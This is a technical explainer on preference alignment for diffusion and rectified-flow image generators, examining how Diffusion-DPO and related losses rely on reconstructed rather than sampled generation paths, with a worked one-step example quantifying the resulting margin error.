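# Training on reconstructed rather than sampled generation paths in preference alignment

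## How models that generate in steps are trained on preferences

Preference alignment is a training stage that comes after a generative model has learned to produce plausible output. People compare two outputs made for the same request, and training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs like the ones they picked. The method was developed mainly on language models, and researchers have since applied it to diffusion and flow models, the two closely related families behind most image and video generators.

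These models start from random noise and turn it into an image over many small steps. The sequence of states from the noise to the finished image, written x_T, ..., x_1, x_0, is the generation path, and the finished image x_0 is its endpoint. Preference training needs the states in between, but *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that preference datasets usually keep only the finished winner and loser. Developers therefore estimate the missing states afterwards. This reconstructed path may differ a good deal from a sampled path, which a model actually followed while generating the image, and the difference can distort what the model learns.

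### Diffusion models and their samplers

A diffusion model learns by undoing damage. The damage consists of mixing a clean image x_0 with Gaussian noise ε, a set of independent random values of the same shape as the image:

x_t = √α_t x_0 + √(1−α_t) ε

Here t = 0 is the clean image and t = T is almost pure noise, a convention that holds throughout. The number α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. At α_t = 0.25, for instance, x_t contains half of the image's signal plus 0.87 times the noise. (In most text-to-image systems x_0 is a compressed code for the image, which a separate network decodes into pixels. The mathematics is the same.)

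*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) made this practical, using T = 1000 steps. Each training step draws an image, a random t and a random ε, and forms x_t from them. A network ε_θ, with weights θ, then takes x_t and t and predicts the noise. Training reduces the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖². Text-to-image models also take the prompt, written c below.

The sampler draws x_T from pure noise and denoises it step by step until it reaches x_0. At each step, it draws x_{t−1} from a Gaussian p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t). The network's noise prediction determines the mean μ_θ, and a fixed schedule sets the variance σ_t². Two runs from the same x_T will diverge because every step adds new randomness.

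That randomness turns out to be optional. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, wrote down a family of samplers that all use the same trained network:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} x̂_0 + √(1−α_{t−1}−σ_t²) ε_θ(x_t, t) + σ_t z

The first term contains x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1−α_t) ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t, the clean image that the current noise guess implies. The second puts part of the guessed noise back, and the third adds fresh noise z. One choice of σ_t recovers the sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting σ_t = 0 gives DDIM, which is deterministic, so x_T determines everything after it. DDIM can also skip most of the steps, and Song and colleagues report good samples 10 to 50 times faster. With small steps, it approximates the solution of an ordinary differential equation, which can also be solved in reverse, from image to noise.

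Switching samplers requires no retraining because the noise-prediction loss depends only on how x_t relates to x_0 at each t, not on how x_t relates to x_{t−1}. The same weights can therefore produce quite different distributions over paths, depending on the sampler. This matters for preference training because "the path that led to this image" is defined only for a given sampler.

### Rectified flow

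Newer image generators often use a simpler mixture, in which t runs from 0 to 1 and x_T still denotes the starting noise:

x_t = (1−t) x_0 + t x_T

Rectified flow uses a straight path from image to noise. The network predicts a velocity v_θ(x_t, t), with x_T − x_0 as its training target, and the sampler starts at the noise and moves against the velocity until t = 0. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) used this design for Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. They argue for it mainly because it reduces computation, since following a curved path takes many network evaluations, whereas a perfectly straight one would need a single step.

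The paths of a trained model are only roughly straight, however. Many training lines pass through the same point x_t, each joining a different image to a different noise, and the network can at best predict their average direction there. *Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022), which reverses the time convention by putting noise at 0 and data at 1, proves that the resulting flow has the same distribution of states as the training lines at every time. It also notes that the distribution over whole trajectories generally differs. The flow's paths cannot cross, so where two training lines cross, the flow in effect swaps their destinations. A line drawn from a finished image to random noise is therefore a valid training example for the network, even though the trained model would not follow that line.

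### From comparisons to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt c, a winner x_0^w and a loser x_0^l. To learn from such pairs one needs some account of how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each output has a hidden reward r(c, x_0), and that the chance of the winner beating the loser depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(winner preferred) = sigmoid(r(c, x_0^w) − r(c, x_0^l)), where sigmoid(u) = 1/(1+e^(−u))

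Equal rewards give a coin toss. A gap of 1 gives about 73%.

The older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the generator to score well on it. A penalty keeps the generator near a reference model p_ref, the frozen model from which preference training starts. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The best possible generator under that penalised objective has a known form:

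p_best(x_0 | c) = p_ref(x_0 | c) exp(r(c, x_0)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is a normalising constant, a sum over every possible output, and hopeless to compute. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward:

r(c, x_0) = β log [p_best(x_0 | c) / p_ref(x_0 | c)] + β log Z(c)

Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(c) terms cancel. Putting the model in training, p_θ, in the place of p_best gives the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

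L = −log sigmoid( β [ log p_θ(x_0^w | c)/p_ref(x_0^w | c) − log p_θ(x_0^l | c)/p_ref(x_0^l | c) ] )

The quantity in square brackets is the preference margin. It starts at zero because the two models start out identical, and the loss falls as it grows. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. A smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to fit the preferences.

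### Why the comparison moves to whole paths

Everything in the DPO loss hangs on log p_θ(x_0 | c), the log-probability of one particular finished output. A language model supplies this almost for free, by adding up the log-probabilities of the tokens in the text. A diffusion model does not. Many different paths can end in the same image, and the probability of the image is the integral over all of them:

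p_θ(x_0 | c) = ∫ p_θ(x_0, x_1, ..., x_T | c) dx_1 ... dx_T

Nobody can evaluate this directly, because T is in the hundreds and each state is as large as an image. Deterministic samplers make it possible to use the change-of-variables formula instead, which tracks how the flow stretches and squeezes probability along the path. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as computationally intensive too, and adds that gradients passed back through an entire sampling run can vanish or explode.

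The probability of a complete path, on the other hand, is easy. It is the probability of the starting noise times the probabilities of the successive Gaussian steps. Both models draw their starting noise from the same distribution, so that factor cancels, and the log-ratio for a path becomes a sum over t of

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)/p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = ( ‖x_{t−1} − μ_ref‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ‖² ) / (2σ_t²)

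In words, the current model gains on the reference wherever its predicted mean lands nearer to the state that actually came next. (The formula requires σ_t > 0. A DDIM step has no spread, and so no density of this kind.)

Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO, the method from which most later work starts, accordingly moves the comparison from images to paths. It assigns a reward to each whole path and treats the reward of an image as the average over the paths that could have produced it. The penalty likewise compares distributions over paths, which is at least as strict as comparing distributions over images. Writing ρ(path) for the summed log-ratio, the loss becomes

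L = −log sigmoid( β [ average of ρ over winner paths − average of ρ over loser paths ] )

The averages are taken over the path posterior, p_θ(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0, c), which is the distribution over paths the current model could have taken to reach the given image.

Lai and colleagues list three obstacles to using this loss directly. First, sampling from the path posterior is generally intractable, because the sampler runs from noise to image and cannot be made to end at a particular image. Second, the posterior changes with θ, which makes the gradient noisy. Third, the sums are long. At T = 1000, with two models and two images, a single pair requires about 4,000 network evaluations.

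A standard inequality solves the problem of length. Because −log sigmoid is convex, moving an average from inside it to outside never lowers the result. Training can therefore minimise an upper bound that uses one randomly chosen step per pair, scaled up by T, instead of the whole sum. The first obstacle remains, because even a single step needs an x_t and an x_{t−1} from a path that ends at the stored image, and the dataset lacks those states. Diffusion-DPO makes them by adding fresh noise to the image. D3PO, a closely related method, takes them from the model's own denoising run, as the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains, but that means generating the images anew.

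### Whose images are they?

Data are on-policy when the model being trained generated them with its current weights, and off-policy otherwise. The standard DPO recipe samples pairs from the reference model, so they are on-policy for the first update and slightly off-policy after it. But developers prefer to reuse public datasets, which are off-policy from the start. The difference between the stored endpoints and what the current model would generate is source mismatch. To reduce it, Rafailov and colleagues first fitted the reference model to the winning answers when they had no access to the model that produced a dataset. Source mismatch is separate from the missing path, because a developer who generates images with the current model and saves only the images has fully on-policy data with no paths.

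Pick-a-Pic, the dataset that much of this research uses, has both problems. For *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues built a web application in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and clicked on the better one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one and asked again, so consecutive pairs often share an image. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) counts 959,040 pairs in the training set of the second version, Pick-a-Pic v2, but only 1,029,802 distinct combinations of prompt and image. If no pairs shared an image, there would be nearly twice as many combinations. In *InPO* (2025), Lu, Wang and colleagues follow the usual practice of dropping the roughly 12% of comparisons without a clear preference, which leaves 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts.

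Each record contains a prompt, two images and a label, but not the starting noise or intermediate states. The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and several variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and *FestDPO* (2026) gives the same list for the second version of the dataset. The application also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers generation. The winner and loser can come from different models, and users usually preferred Dreamlike's images to those of Stable Diffusion 2.1. A developer who trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 on these pairs is therefore training it largely on other models' images. The mismatch is greater for Stable Diffusion 3 or Flux, which *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes as rectified flow models, because neither produced any image in the dataset.

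### Scores that stand in for people

Asking people to judge every new model is slow and expensive, so most experiments report automatic scores. CLIP is a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned it on the Pick-a-Pic choices to make PickScore. The Human Preference Score (HPS) was made the same way from other data, and its second version was trained on 798,090 human choices, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). *ImageReward* (2023) describes a reward model trained on 136,892 pairs that hired annotators compared. The aesthetic score rates how attractive an image looks and ignores the prompt.

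All four are learned proxies for human judgement, and their accuracy varies. Kirstain and colleagues tested how often each agreed with real users on held-out Pick-a-Pic prompts, giving half credit where only one side declared a tie. PickScore got 70.5%, the first version of HPS 66.7% and ImageReward 61.1%. The aesthetic score got 56.8%, no better than random guessing. Human judges got 68.0%, but they were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind.

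PickScore had an advantage in its own tests because they used the kind of data it was trained on. A model trained on Pick-a-Pic has also learned from the same users' choices as PickScore, so a gain in its PickScore is weaker evidence of better images than a win among new human judges would be. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) add in *HPSv3* that the earlier scores learned mainly from images by Stable Diffusion and its variants, and that it remains unproven how well they judge images from newer kinds of model.

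## What is lost when only the finished output is stored

A preference dataset that keeps only finished images can distort training in two ways. The states reconstructed for an image may differ from those the model would have passed through to generate it, and the model may rarely generate such an image at all.

The first problem is path error, the distortion caused by a reconstructed path differing from the path posterior. One can calculate it for a single output, regardless of who or what made it. The second is source mismatch, which is a property of the whole dataset and would remain even if every image had a perfect path. A language model that generates one token at a time can have source mismatch but no path error, because the finished text contains the full path.

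### Four combinations of output and path

In the cleanest arrangement, the model generates an output, saves every state along the way and trains on those states before its weights change. The source and the path then both match exactly. The sampler draws the path and the endpoint together, so the paths of all runs that end at a given x_0 follow the path posterior by definition, and the saved path is one exact draw from it. D3PO works this way, but one draw is not the whole posterior. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) raises this point about TraceRL, a training method for text diffusion models. TraceRL uses the likelihood along the one path the model took, whereas the probability of the text is a sum over every path that ends in it.

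Keeping the current model's outputs but discarding their paths leaves only path error, as in the Diffusion-DPO baseline in *PrefPI* (2026). In each round, the current model, which generates an agent's behaviour, produces a new batch. Training then compares the preferred and unpreferred samples by how well the network predicts noise mixed into them. The plain version was unstable, but capping the unpreferred sample's contribution, among other changes, made it much steadier. Source mismatch can hardly explain the instability, because each round starts from the model that made the batch. It is also unclear whether the rebuilt paths caused it, because the unpreferred term can grow without limit on exact paths too.

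Training on a rebuilt path can even be better than training on the sampled one. In *Advantage Weighted Matching*, Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two reinforcement learning methods that weight each new output by how far its reward exceeds the average of its group. Flow-GRPO trains on the sampled path, while their method, AWM, keeps the endpoint and adds fresh noise to it. They prove that under idealised conditions both methods give the same expected gradient at the weights that generated the outputs, but the sampled path gives a noisier estimate of it. This is because the network's target on a sampled path is the next state, x_{t−1}, which is partly noise, while AWM uses the clean x_0.

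GenEval tests whether images show the right objects, counts, colours and positions. AWM brought Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to a GenEval score of 0.95, matching Flow-GRPO, in about a sixteenth of the GPU time, and later reached 0.985. The two methods also used different samplers, so the choice of path does not explain the whole gain. The proof assumes that the model's denoising runs have the same joint distribution as its outputs with noise added back. A perfectly trained model meets that condition, but fine-tuning can break it, as the worked example below shows.

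Most public preference data combine an output that the model being trained did not generate with a reconstructed path, so they have both problems. The source mismatch does not make any single comparison wrong. Lai and colleagues note that a reward can be fitted to labelled pairs that do not come from the reference model, though pairs from nearby models make the reward more reliable in the region where it will be used. The loss is still valid, but it may be computed on images that matter little to the model being trained.

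In the extreme case, *RealDPO* (2025) uses real videos as winners, which have no original sampling path because no model generated them. The path posterior still exists, because a sampler whose last step adds Gaussian noise gives every possible x_0 some probability density. Path error is not necessarily largest in this case. The reference model was pre-trained to remove noise from real data, so a noised real video may suit it better than a noised image from another generator.

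Finally, a developer may store the model's own outputs, perhaps with their paths, and then train on them for thousands of updates. Both errors start at zero and grow as the weights change. Lu and colleagues' noise-tracked dataset is an example. Before fine-tuning, the model generated two images for each of 20,000 prompts, and the dataset kept each image's starting noise. In their formulas, that noise is a draw from p_θ(x_T | x_0), which is strictly true only until the first update.

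How fast such data go stale depends on the training. Xue and colleagues generated samples with a lagging average of the model's weights and corrected for the lag with importance weighting. The results were competitive but slightly worse than with the current weights. AWM reconstructs the path in both cases, so this comparison measures the effect of source mismatch and hardly any of the effect of path error.

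### What the path adds to the margin

The size of path error follows from one line of probability. Any path that ends at x_0 has probability p_θ(x_0) × p_θ(path | x_0), where "path" stands for x_1, ..., x_T. (The prompt c is the same throughout and drops out of the notation.) Dividing by the same expression for the reference model and taking logarithms gives

log [p_θ(path, x_0) / p_ref(path, x_0)] = log [p_θ(x_0) / p_ref(x_0)] + log [p_θ(path | x_0) / p_ref(path | x_0)]

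Now average both sides over paths from some reconstruction method r(path | x_0), which can be anything at all. The first term on the right does not depend on the path, so it stays as it is. In the second, adding and subtracting log r(path | x_0) leaves the difference of two Kullback-Leibler divergences:

average path log-ratio = log [p_θ(x_0) / p_ref(x_0)] + KL(r ‖ p_ref(path | x_0)) − KL(r ‖ p_θ(path | x_0))

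Path-based training computes the left side, while DPO calls for the first term on the right. The two divergences make up the error. Each is zero when the rebuilt paths follow the distribution they are compared with, and positive otherwise. The error is positive when the rebuilt paths resemble the current model's paths more than the reference model's, and negative when the reverse holds.

The derivation does not depend on the source of x_0, so it has no separate term for source mismatch. The mismatch matters only indirectly, because it determines the outputs at which the two divergences are evaluated.

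Exact paths do not remove the error. If r is the current model's own path posterior, the second divergence vanishes but the first remains, so the path log-ratio is too high by KL(p_θ(path | x_0) ‖ p_ref(path | x_0)). If r is the reference model's path posterior, the log-ratio is too low by KL(p_ref(path | x_0) ‖ p_θ(path | x_0)). Lu and colleagues defend stored noise by arguing that it brings the reconstruction closer to the current model's path posterior. That shrinks one of the two divergences, which by itself does not guarantee a more accurate log-ratio.

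The bias comes from averaging logarithms. Averaging the probability ratio over the reference model's path posterior and then taking the logarithm gives log p_θ(x_0)/p_ref(x_0) exactly. Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) prove this in *GenPO++* for a robot controller with one extra hidden state and an older copy of the model as the reference. For an image model, the ratio is a product over hundreds of steps, so a few sampled paths with large ratios would tend to dominate the average. This is a familiar weakness of importance weights and a good reason to work with logarithms and accept some bias.

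#### The same identity in reinforcement learning

When the reconstruction uses fresh noise, the identity was already known in another form. The noise-prediction loss used in pre-training, suitably weighted, is the negative of the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which equals log p_θ(x_0) minus the divergence between noised paths and the path posterior. In *Flow Matching Policy Gradients*, McAllister, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for simulated robots using the difference between the ELBOs under the current and previous model weights. They showed that this difference equals the true log-ratio plus the decrease in the divergence. They saw the extra term as a benefit, because raising the ELBO of a good action both makes the action more likely and tightens the bound.

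Hu and colleagues object that this covers only half the cases. For a bad action, training lowers the ELBO, and it can do so by widening the gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood without making the action any less likely. They report that the biased ratio caused instability, and that their exact ratio did as well or better on simulated and real robot tasks. Their method also changes the solver that generates the actions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the bias. Still, the objection applies directly to DPO, where every pair includes a loser. Training can reduce the loss in part by making the network worse at denoising the loser's rebuilt path, while the network still produces the loser as often as before.

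The gradient makes this precise. With the rebuilt paths held fixed, only the second divergence depends on θ, so the gradient of the path log-ratio is

∇ log p_θ(x_0) − ∇ KL(r ‖ p_θ(path | x_0))

If r is the current path posterior, the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes. Exact paths therefore push each output's probability in the right direction, and their bias affects only how heavily the loss weights the pair. With any other reconstruction, part of the update generally changes which paths the model takes to an output. This can happen from the first step, when the two models are identical and the margin is zero.

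### A one-step example

Every quantity can be computed by hand for a model that has one step and whose "image" is a single number. The starting noise is x_1 ~ N(0, 1), and the model generates x_0 ~ N(b x_1, 0.5), where the second number is the variance. Training can change only b. The reference model has b = √0.5 ≈ 0.707, so its outputs have variance 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Reconstruction mixes x_0 with fresh noise to draw x_1 from N(√0.5 x_0, 0.5), which is the mixing formula of a diffusion model with α = 0.5. The winner is x_0 = 2 and the loser is x_0 = 1.

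Suppose that training has raised b to 1. The outputs now have variance b² + 0.5 = 1.5, and comparing the two Gaussian densities gives

log p_θ(x_0)/p_ref(x_0) = x_0²/2 − x_0²/3 − ½ log 1.5 = x_0²/6 − 0.203

That is 0.464 for the winner and −0.036 for the loser, so the true margin, before multiplication by β, is 0.500.

The path version compares how well each model predicts x_0 from x_1. Twice the variance is 1, so the denominator disappears:

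(x_0 − √0.5 x_1)² − (x_0 − x_1)² = 0.586 x_0 x_1 − 0.5 x_1²

All that remains is to average x_1 and x_1² over the chosen reconstruction.

For exact paths, the standard rule for Gaussians gives the path posterior N(b x_0/(b² + 0.5), 0.5/(b² + 0.5)), which is N(0.667 x_0, 0.333) when b = 1. The average of x_1 is then 0.667 x_0, and the average of x_1² is the squared mean plus the variance, 0.444 x_0² + 0.333. Substituting these averages gives 0.1683 x_0² − 0.167. The constants cancel in the margin, which is (2² − 1²) × 0.1683 = 0.505. For fresh noise, x_1 averages 0.707 x_0 and x_1² averages 0.5 x_0² + 0.5, which gives 0.1642 x_0² − 0.25 and a margin of 0.493.

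Repeating the calculation at b = 1.5 gives the lower half of this table.

| b | Paths | Winner's log-ratio | Loser's log-ratio | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none (true probabilities) | 0.464 | −0.036 | 0.500 |
| 1 | exact | 0.507 | 0.002 | 0.505 |
| 1 | fresh noise | 0.407 | −0.086 | 0.493 |
| 1.5 | none (true probabilities) | 0.767 | −0.188 | 0.955 |
| 1.5 | exact | 1.059 | 0.026 | 1.033 |
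| 1.5 | fresh noise | 0.110 | −0.629 | 0.739 |

The signs match the identity. Setting b = √0.5 in the rule for the posterior gives N(√0.5 x_0, 0.5), so in this example fresh noise happens to be the reference model's exact path posterior. The log-ratios from fresh noise are therefore too low, while those from the current model's paths are too high. Averaging the ratios instead of their logarithms also gives the expected result. At b = 1, the average ratio over the winner's fresh-noise paths is 1.590, and its logarithm is 0.464.

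At b = 1, the individual errors are about 0.04 to 0.06, but they mostly cancel between winner and loser, leaving an error of 1% of the margin for exact paths and 1.5% for fresh noise. At b = 1.5, the errors are several times larger and cancel less, so the margin is 8% too large with exact paths and 23% too small with fresh noise.

Fresh noise is worse for training than it looks from the table, because the slope of the margin matters more than its value. The true margin keeps rising with b, towards a limit of 1.5. The fresh-noise margin is 3(√2 b − 0.75 − 0.5 b²), which peaks at 0.75 when b = √2 ≈ 1.41 and then falls. At b = 1.5 the true slope is about +0.60 and the fresh-noise slope is about −0.26, so training on this pair with averaged fresh-noise paths would lower b.

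Fresh noise always places x_1 near 0.707 x_0, and at b = 1.41 the model maps that point onto x_0. A larger b overshoots x_0, and does so by more for the winner than for the loser. Exact paths change as the model changes and give the correct slope at every b, provided training treats the drawn paths as fixed.

This brake is not necessarily harmful. Like β, it keeps the model near the reference, and a developer might even welcome that. But it results from the mismatch between paths, and no one chose its strength.

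The example also shows why the equivalence proved by Xue and colleagues can fail after fine-tuning. At b = 1 the model's own outputs have variance 1.5, so adding noise to them gives an x_1 with variance 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.25. The sampler starts from an x_1 with variance 1, so even starting points rebuilt from the model's own outputs no longer match the ones it uses.

### When the error cancels

The margin is the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, so an error common to both cancels. If training leaves b at √0.5 and only adds a constant d to the mean of x_0, the true log-ratio is d x_0 − d²/2. Fresh noise gives d x_0 − d², which is too low by d²/2, and exact paths give d x_0, which is too high by d²/2. Neither error depends on x_0, so all three methods give a margin of d(2 − 1) = d for any d.

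A constant shift moves the path posterior by the same amount for every output and leaves its width unchanged, so the divergences are the same for the winner and the loser. Changing b, by contrast, moves the posterior further for larger outputs. In general, training distorts the margin unless it alters the paths to winners and losers equally. Training an image model seems unlikely to amount to a uniform shift, since its purpose is to treat some images differently from others.

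Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rely on this kind of cancellation in *LLaDA 1.5*. They aligned a text diffusion model, which generates by filling in masked words, with a DPO margin made of four ELBOs, for the winner and loser under both the current and reference models. They consider the ELBO's bias negligible for a well-trained model when the steps are very small, and think the symmetry of the DPO loss helps reduce any remaining bias. *GDSD* (2026), also about text diffusion models, by contrast calls the gap non-negligible and links the resulting errors in probability ratios to weaker performance and even training collapse.

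This disagreement may be partly about which model is meant. The reference model is well trained in the relevant sense. The current model is too at first, but the loss then rewards it for denoising losers badly, so the gap may well widen on those outputs. Symmetry helps only to the extent that winners and losers are affected alike.

*LLaDA 1.5* also describes an error unrelated to the choice of paths. Training estimates each average from a few random draws, and because the sigmoid is nonlinear, noise in the estimated margin shifts the average loss even if the estimate is right on average. Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance of the estimate bounds this bias, and they reduce the variance by using the same random draws for the current and reference models. More draws would also shrink this error, but they would not reduce path error, which would remain even if the averages were exact.

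#### What a single step leaves out

A one-step example cannot show how errors accumulate. The divergence between two path distributions is the sum of contributions from every step, so it could become large over hundreds of steps even if each contribution is small. The example also cannot show how much of that total would cancel between winner and loser in a space with thousands of dimensions. The percentages in the table are specific to outputs of 2 and 1, and we cannot infer anything about Stable Diffusion from them.

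The example also makes fresh noise look better than it is by assuming that noised paths match the reference model exactly. A real reference model has imperfect weights and a sampler with finite steps, so the first divergence is not zero. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), which concerns diffusion models that choose actions, gives two conditions for treating noised paths as the model's own. The model must have been trained to convergence on its original data, and a penalty must keep it close to that starting point during alignment. The first condition limits the first divergence by keeping noised paths close to the reference model's paths, and the second limits the second divergence by keeping the current model's paths close to them too. The first condition is less dependable for foreign outputs, because convergence on one dataset does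 little to show how well the model fits images unlike those in it.

### Samplers without noise

The samplers discussed so far add noise at every step. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, or the usual sampler for rectified flow, the starting noise determines the entire path. *VGGRPO* (2026) describes the relation between starting noise and finished sample as one-to-one. Only one x_T could therefore have led to a given x_0, through only one set of intermediate states, so the path posterior is a single point. In principle, running the sampler backwards should recover that path.

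The path log-ratio is undefined for a deterministic step, which *CrystalGRPO* (2026) calls a Dirac transition, because such a step has no density. For noisy steps, the formula divides by the step's variance. As the noise shrinks, the next state on a path from the current model approaches that model's prediction, while the reference model's prediction stays some distance away. The numerator approaches a positive number and the denominator goes to zero, so the log-ratio grows without limit.

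In the one-step example, suppose b stays at 1 for the current model and √0.5 for the reference, while the variance of the step falls from 0.5 to 0.01. The true margin becomes 1.46, but the margin from exact paths is 13.5. At a variance of 0.001, the two margins are 1.50 and 129. The output probabilities remain well behaved, but the divergence between the two path posteriors grows without bound as each concentrates around a different point.

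How stored noise goes out of date depends on the sampler. With a noisy sampler, an old path is somewhat less typical of the current model than a new one. If the sampler is deterministic, even a small change to the weights generally moves the one valid path, and the old path then has zero probability. The KL divergence is infinite however small the move, so distance between states is a more useful measure of error.

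Several methods work around this problem. Flow-GRPO adds noise at each step and adjusts the drift to compensate, which in the ideal case preserves the distribution of states at every time, including that of the final images. The paths themselves differ, and the posterior over paths given an image again covers more than one path. *MixGRPO* (2025) adds noise only within a moving window of steps and excludes the deterministic steps from its probability ratios. McAllister and colleagues avoid step densities by using an ELBO ratio that requires only the finished output and so works with any sampler, though this introduces the gap discussed above.

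Hu and colleagues instead compute an exact probability ratio for a deterministic sampler. Their solver keeps the previous state along with the current one, which makes each step exactly reversible. The amount each step stretches volume depends only on fixed coefficients, not on the network. Training must then pass gradients back through the whole reversed run. They used five to eight steps for their simulated robot controllers and found that adding more did not steadily improve results. Image generators work in far more dimensions and often take 20 to 50 steps, so it is unclear whether the method would work for them.

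## Rebuilding the path with fresh noise

Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the intractable path posterior with the noising process. Mixing a stored image with random noise gives a state at any step directly, so no sampler has to run. Many later methods keep this substitution and its weaknesses.

### From paths to noise predictions

Diffusion-DPO keeps the path version of the DPO loss but replaces the sampled generation paths of the winner and loser with paths drawn from q(x_1, ..., x_T | x_0), the distribution of states produced by adding noise to x_0 step by step. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025) explicitly describe this replacement and object to it in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*. Lai and colleagues make it without comment by writing noised images into their final formula. Nothing earlier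 in the derivation justifies the replacement, so it is an approximation.

With q in place, everything becomes computable. The mixing formula gives x_t from x_0, and once x_0 and x_t are both known, the next state x_{t−1} has a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance. Averaging the log-ratio of a single step over that Gaussian gives

average of log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)/p_ref(x_{t−1} | x_t) = KL_ref − KL_θ

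where KL_θ is the divergence of the model's step p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t) from q(x_{t−1} | x_t, x_0), and KL_ref is the same for the reference model. (At t = 1 the next state is the image itself, so the log-ratio needs no averaging.) A winner and a loser together give four divergences:

D_t = (KL_ref^w − KL_θ^w) − (KL_ref^l − KL_θ^l)

The margin is the sum of the average D_t over all T steps. Jensen's inequality, the convexity step described earlier, bounds the resulting loss using one random step scaled up by T:

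loss ≤ average over t, x_t^w and x_t^l of −log sigmoid(β T D_t)

The right-hand side bounds the loss computed with q but not the original path loss, because substituting q may have raised or lowered the loss.

All the distributions are Gaussian, so each divergence depends on the distance between two means. Write a_t = α_t/α_{t−1}. The mean under q is

(x_t − (1−a_t) ε / √(1−α_t)) / √a_t

and the model's mean has the same form with its prediction ε_θ in place of the true noise ε. The x_t terms cancel, leaving

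KL_θ = w_t ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + constant, with w_t = (1−a_t)² / (2σ_t² a_t (1−α_t))

The constant depends only on the variances, which the two models share, so it drops out of D_t. The loss for one pair is then

−log sigmoid( −β T w_t [ (‖ε^w − ε_θ(x_t^w)‖² − ‖ε^w − ε_ref(x_t^w)‖²) − (‖ε^l − ε_θ(x_t^l)‖² − ‖ε^l − ε_ref(x_t^l)‖²) ] )

Training lowers the loss by making the current model better than the reference model at denoising the winner and worse than it at denoising the loser. Kim and colleagues write the loss with a constant β in place of βTw_t, which weights every noise level equally, although in the derivation the weight varies with noise level.

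### One training step

For a single pair, the procedure is short:

1. Take a prompt, a winner and a loser from the dataset, and draw a random step t and random noise ε.
2. Mix the noise into both images to get x_t^w and x_t^l.
3. Run the current model and the reference model on both noised images, which gives four noise predictions.
4. Compute the four squared errors and put them into the loss.
5. Update the current model, leaving the reference frozen.

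Suppose the current model's errors are 0.90 on the winner and 1.10 on the loser, and the reference model's are 1.00 and 1.05. The term in square brackets is then (0.90 − 1.00) − (1.10 − 1.05) = −0.15. A third of that comes from the current model denoising the loser worse than the reference does. If βTw_t is 10, the sigmoid of 1.5 is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

For rectified flow, the velocity error replaces the noise error. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCPO*, describe this version, known as FlowDPO. With x_t = (1−t) x_0 + t x_T and a fresh x_T, let

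δ(x_0) = ‖v_θ(x_t) − (x_T − x_0)‖² − ‖v_ref(x_t) − (x_T − x_0)‖²

Up to a constant factor in β, the loss is −log sigmoid(β w(t) [δ(x_0^l) − δ(x_0^w)]), where w(t) is a chosen weight. The derivation above does not cover the usual rectified-flow sampler, which is deterministic and has no step densities to compare, even though the loss looks the same. Han, Liao and colleagues describe their link between DPO and FlowDPO as heuristic. They show that the DPO loss is at most half the FlowDPO loss plus a residual term. That term also depends on the model weights being trained, so lowering the FlowDPO loss alone may not lower the bound.

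### When the substitution is exact

For a sampler that adds noise, q equals the path posterior for every output if the sampler's paths have the same joint distribution as paths made by adding noise back to its finished images. For this to hold, the starting noise must match the distribution at the end of the noising process. The steps must also be small, because the true reverse of a large noising step is generally not Gaussian. Finally, at every x_t, the network must predict the noise averaged over all the ways the model's own outputs could have produced that x_t.

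Pre-training trains the network to predict this average, so a good reference model can come close. Alignment then changes the outputs, which changes the correct average. An ordinary denoising loss on the new outputs would train the network to predict the new average. The preference loss instead rewards large errors on losers, and nothing in it makes the network denoise its new outputs correctly.

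Preference training of robot policies makes the same substitution. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* treats a sequence of actions as the finished output and compares the noise-prediction errors on preferred and rejected sequences. Its preference term leaves out the reference model's errors, and a separate denoising loss on the original dataset constrains the policy. That loss also pulls the network back towards being a true denoiser of the original data, but not of the policy's new actions.

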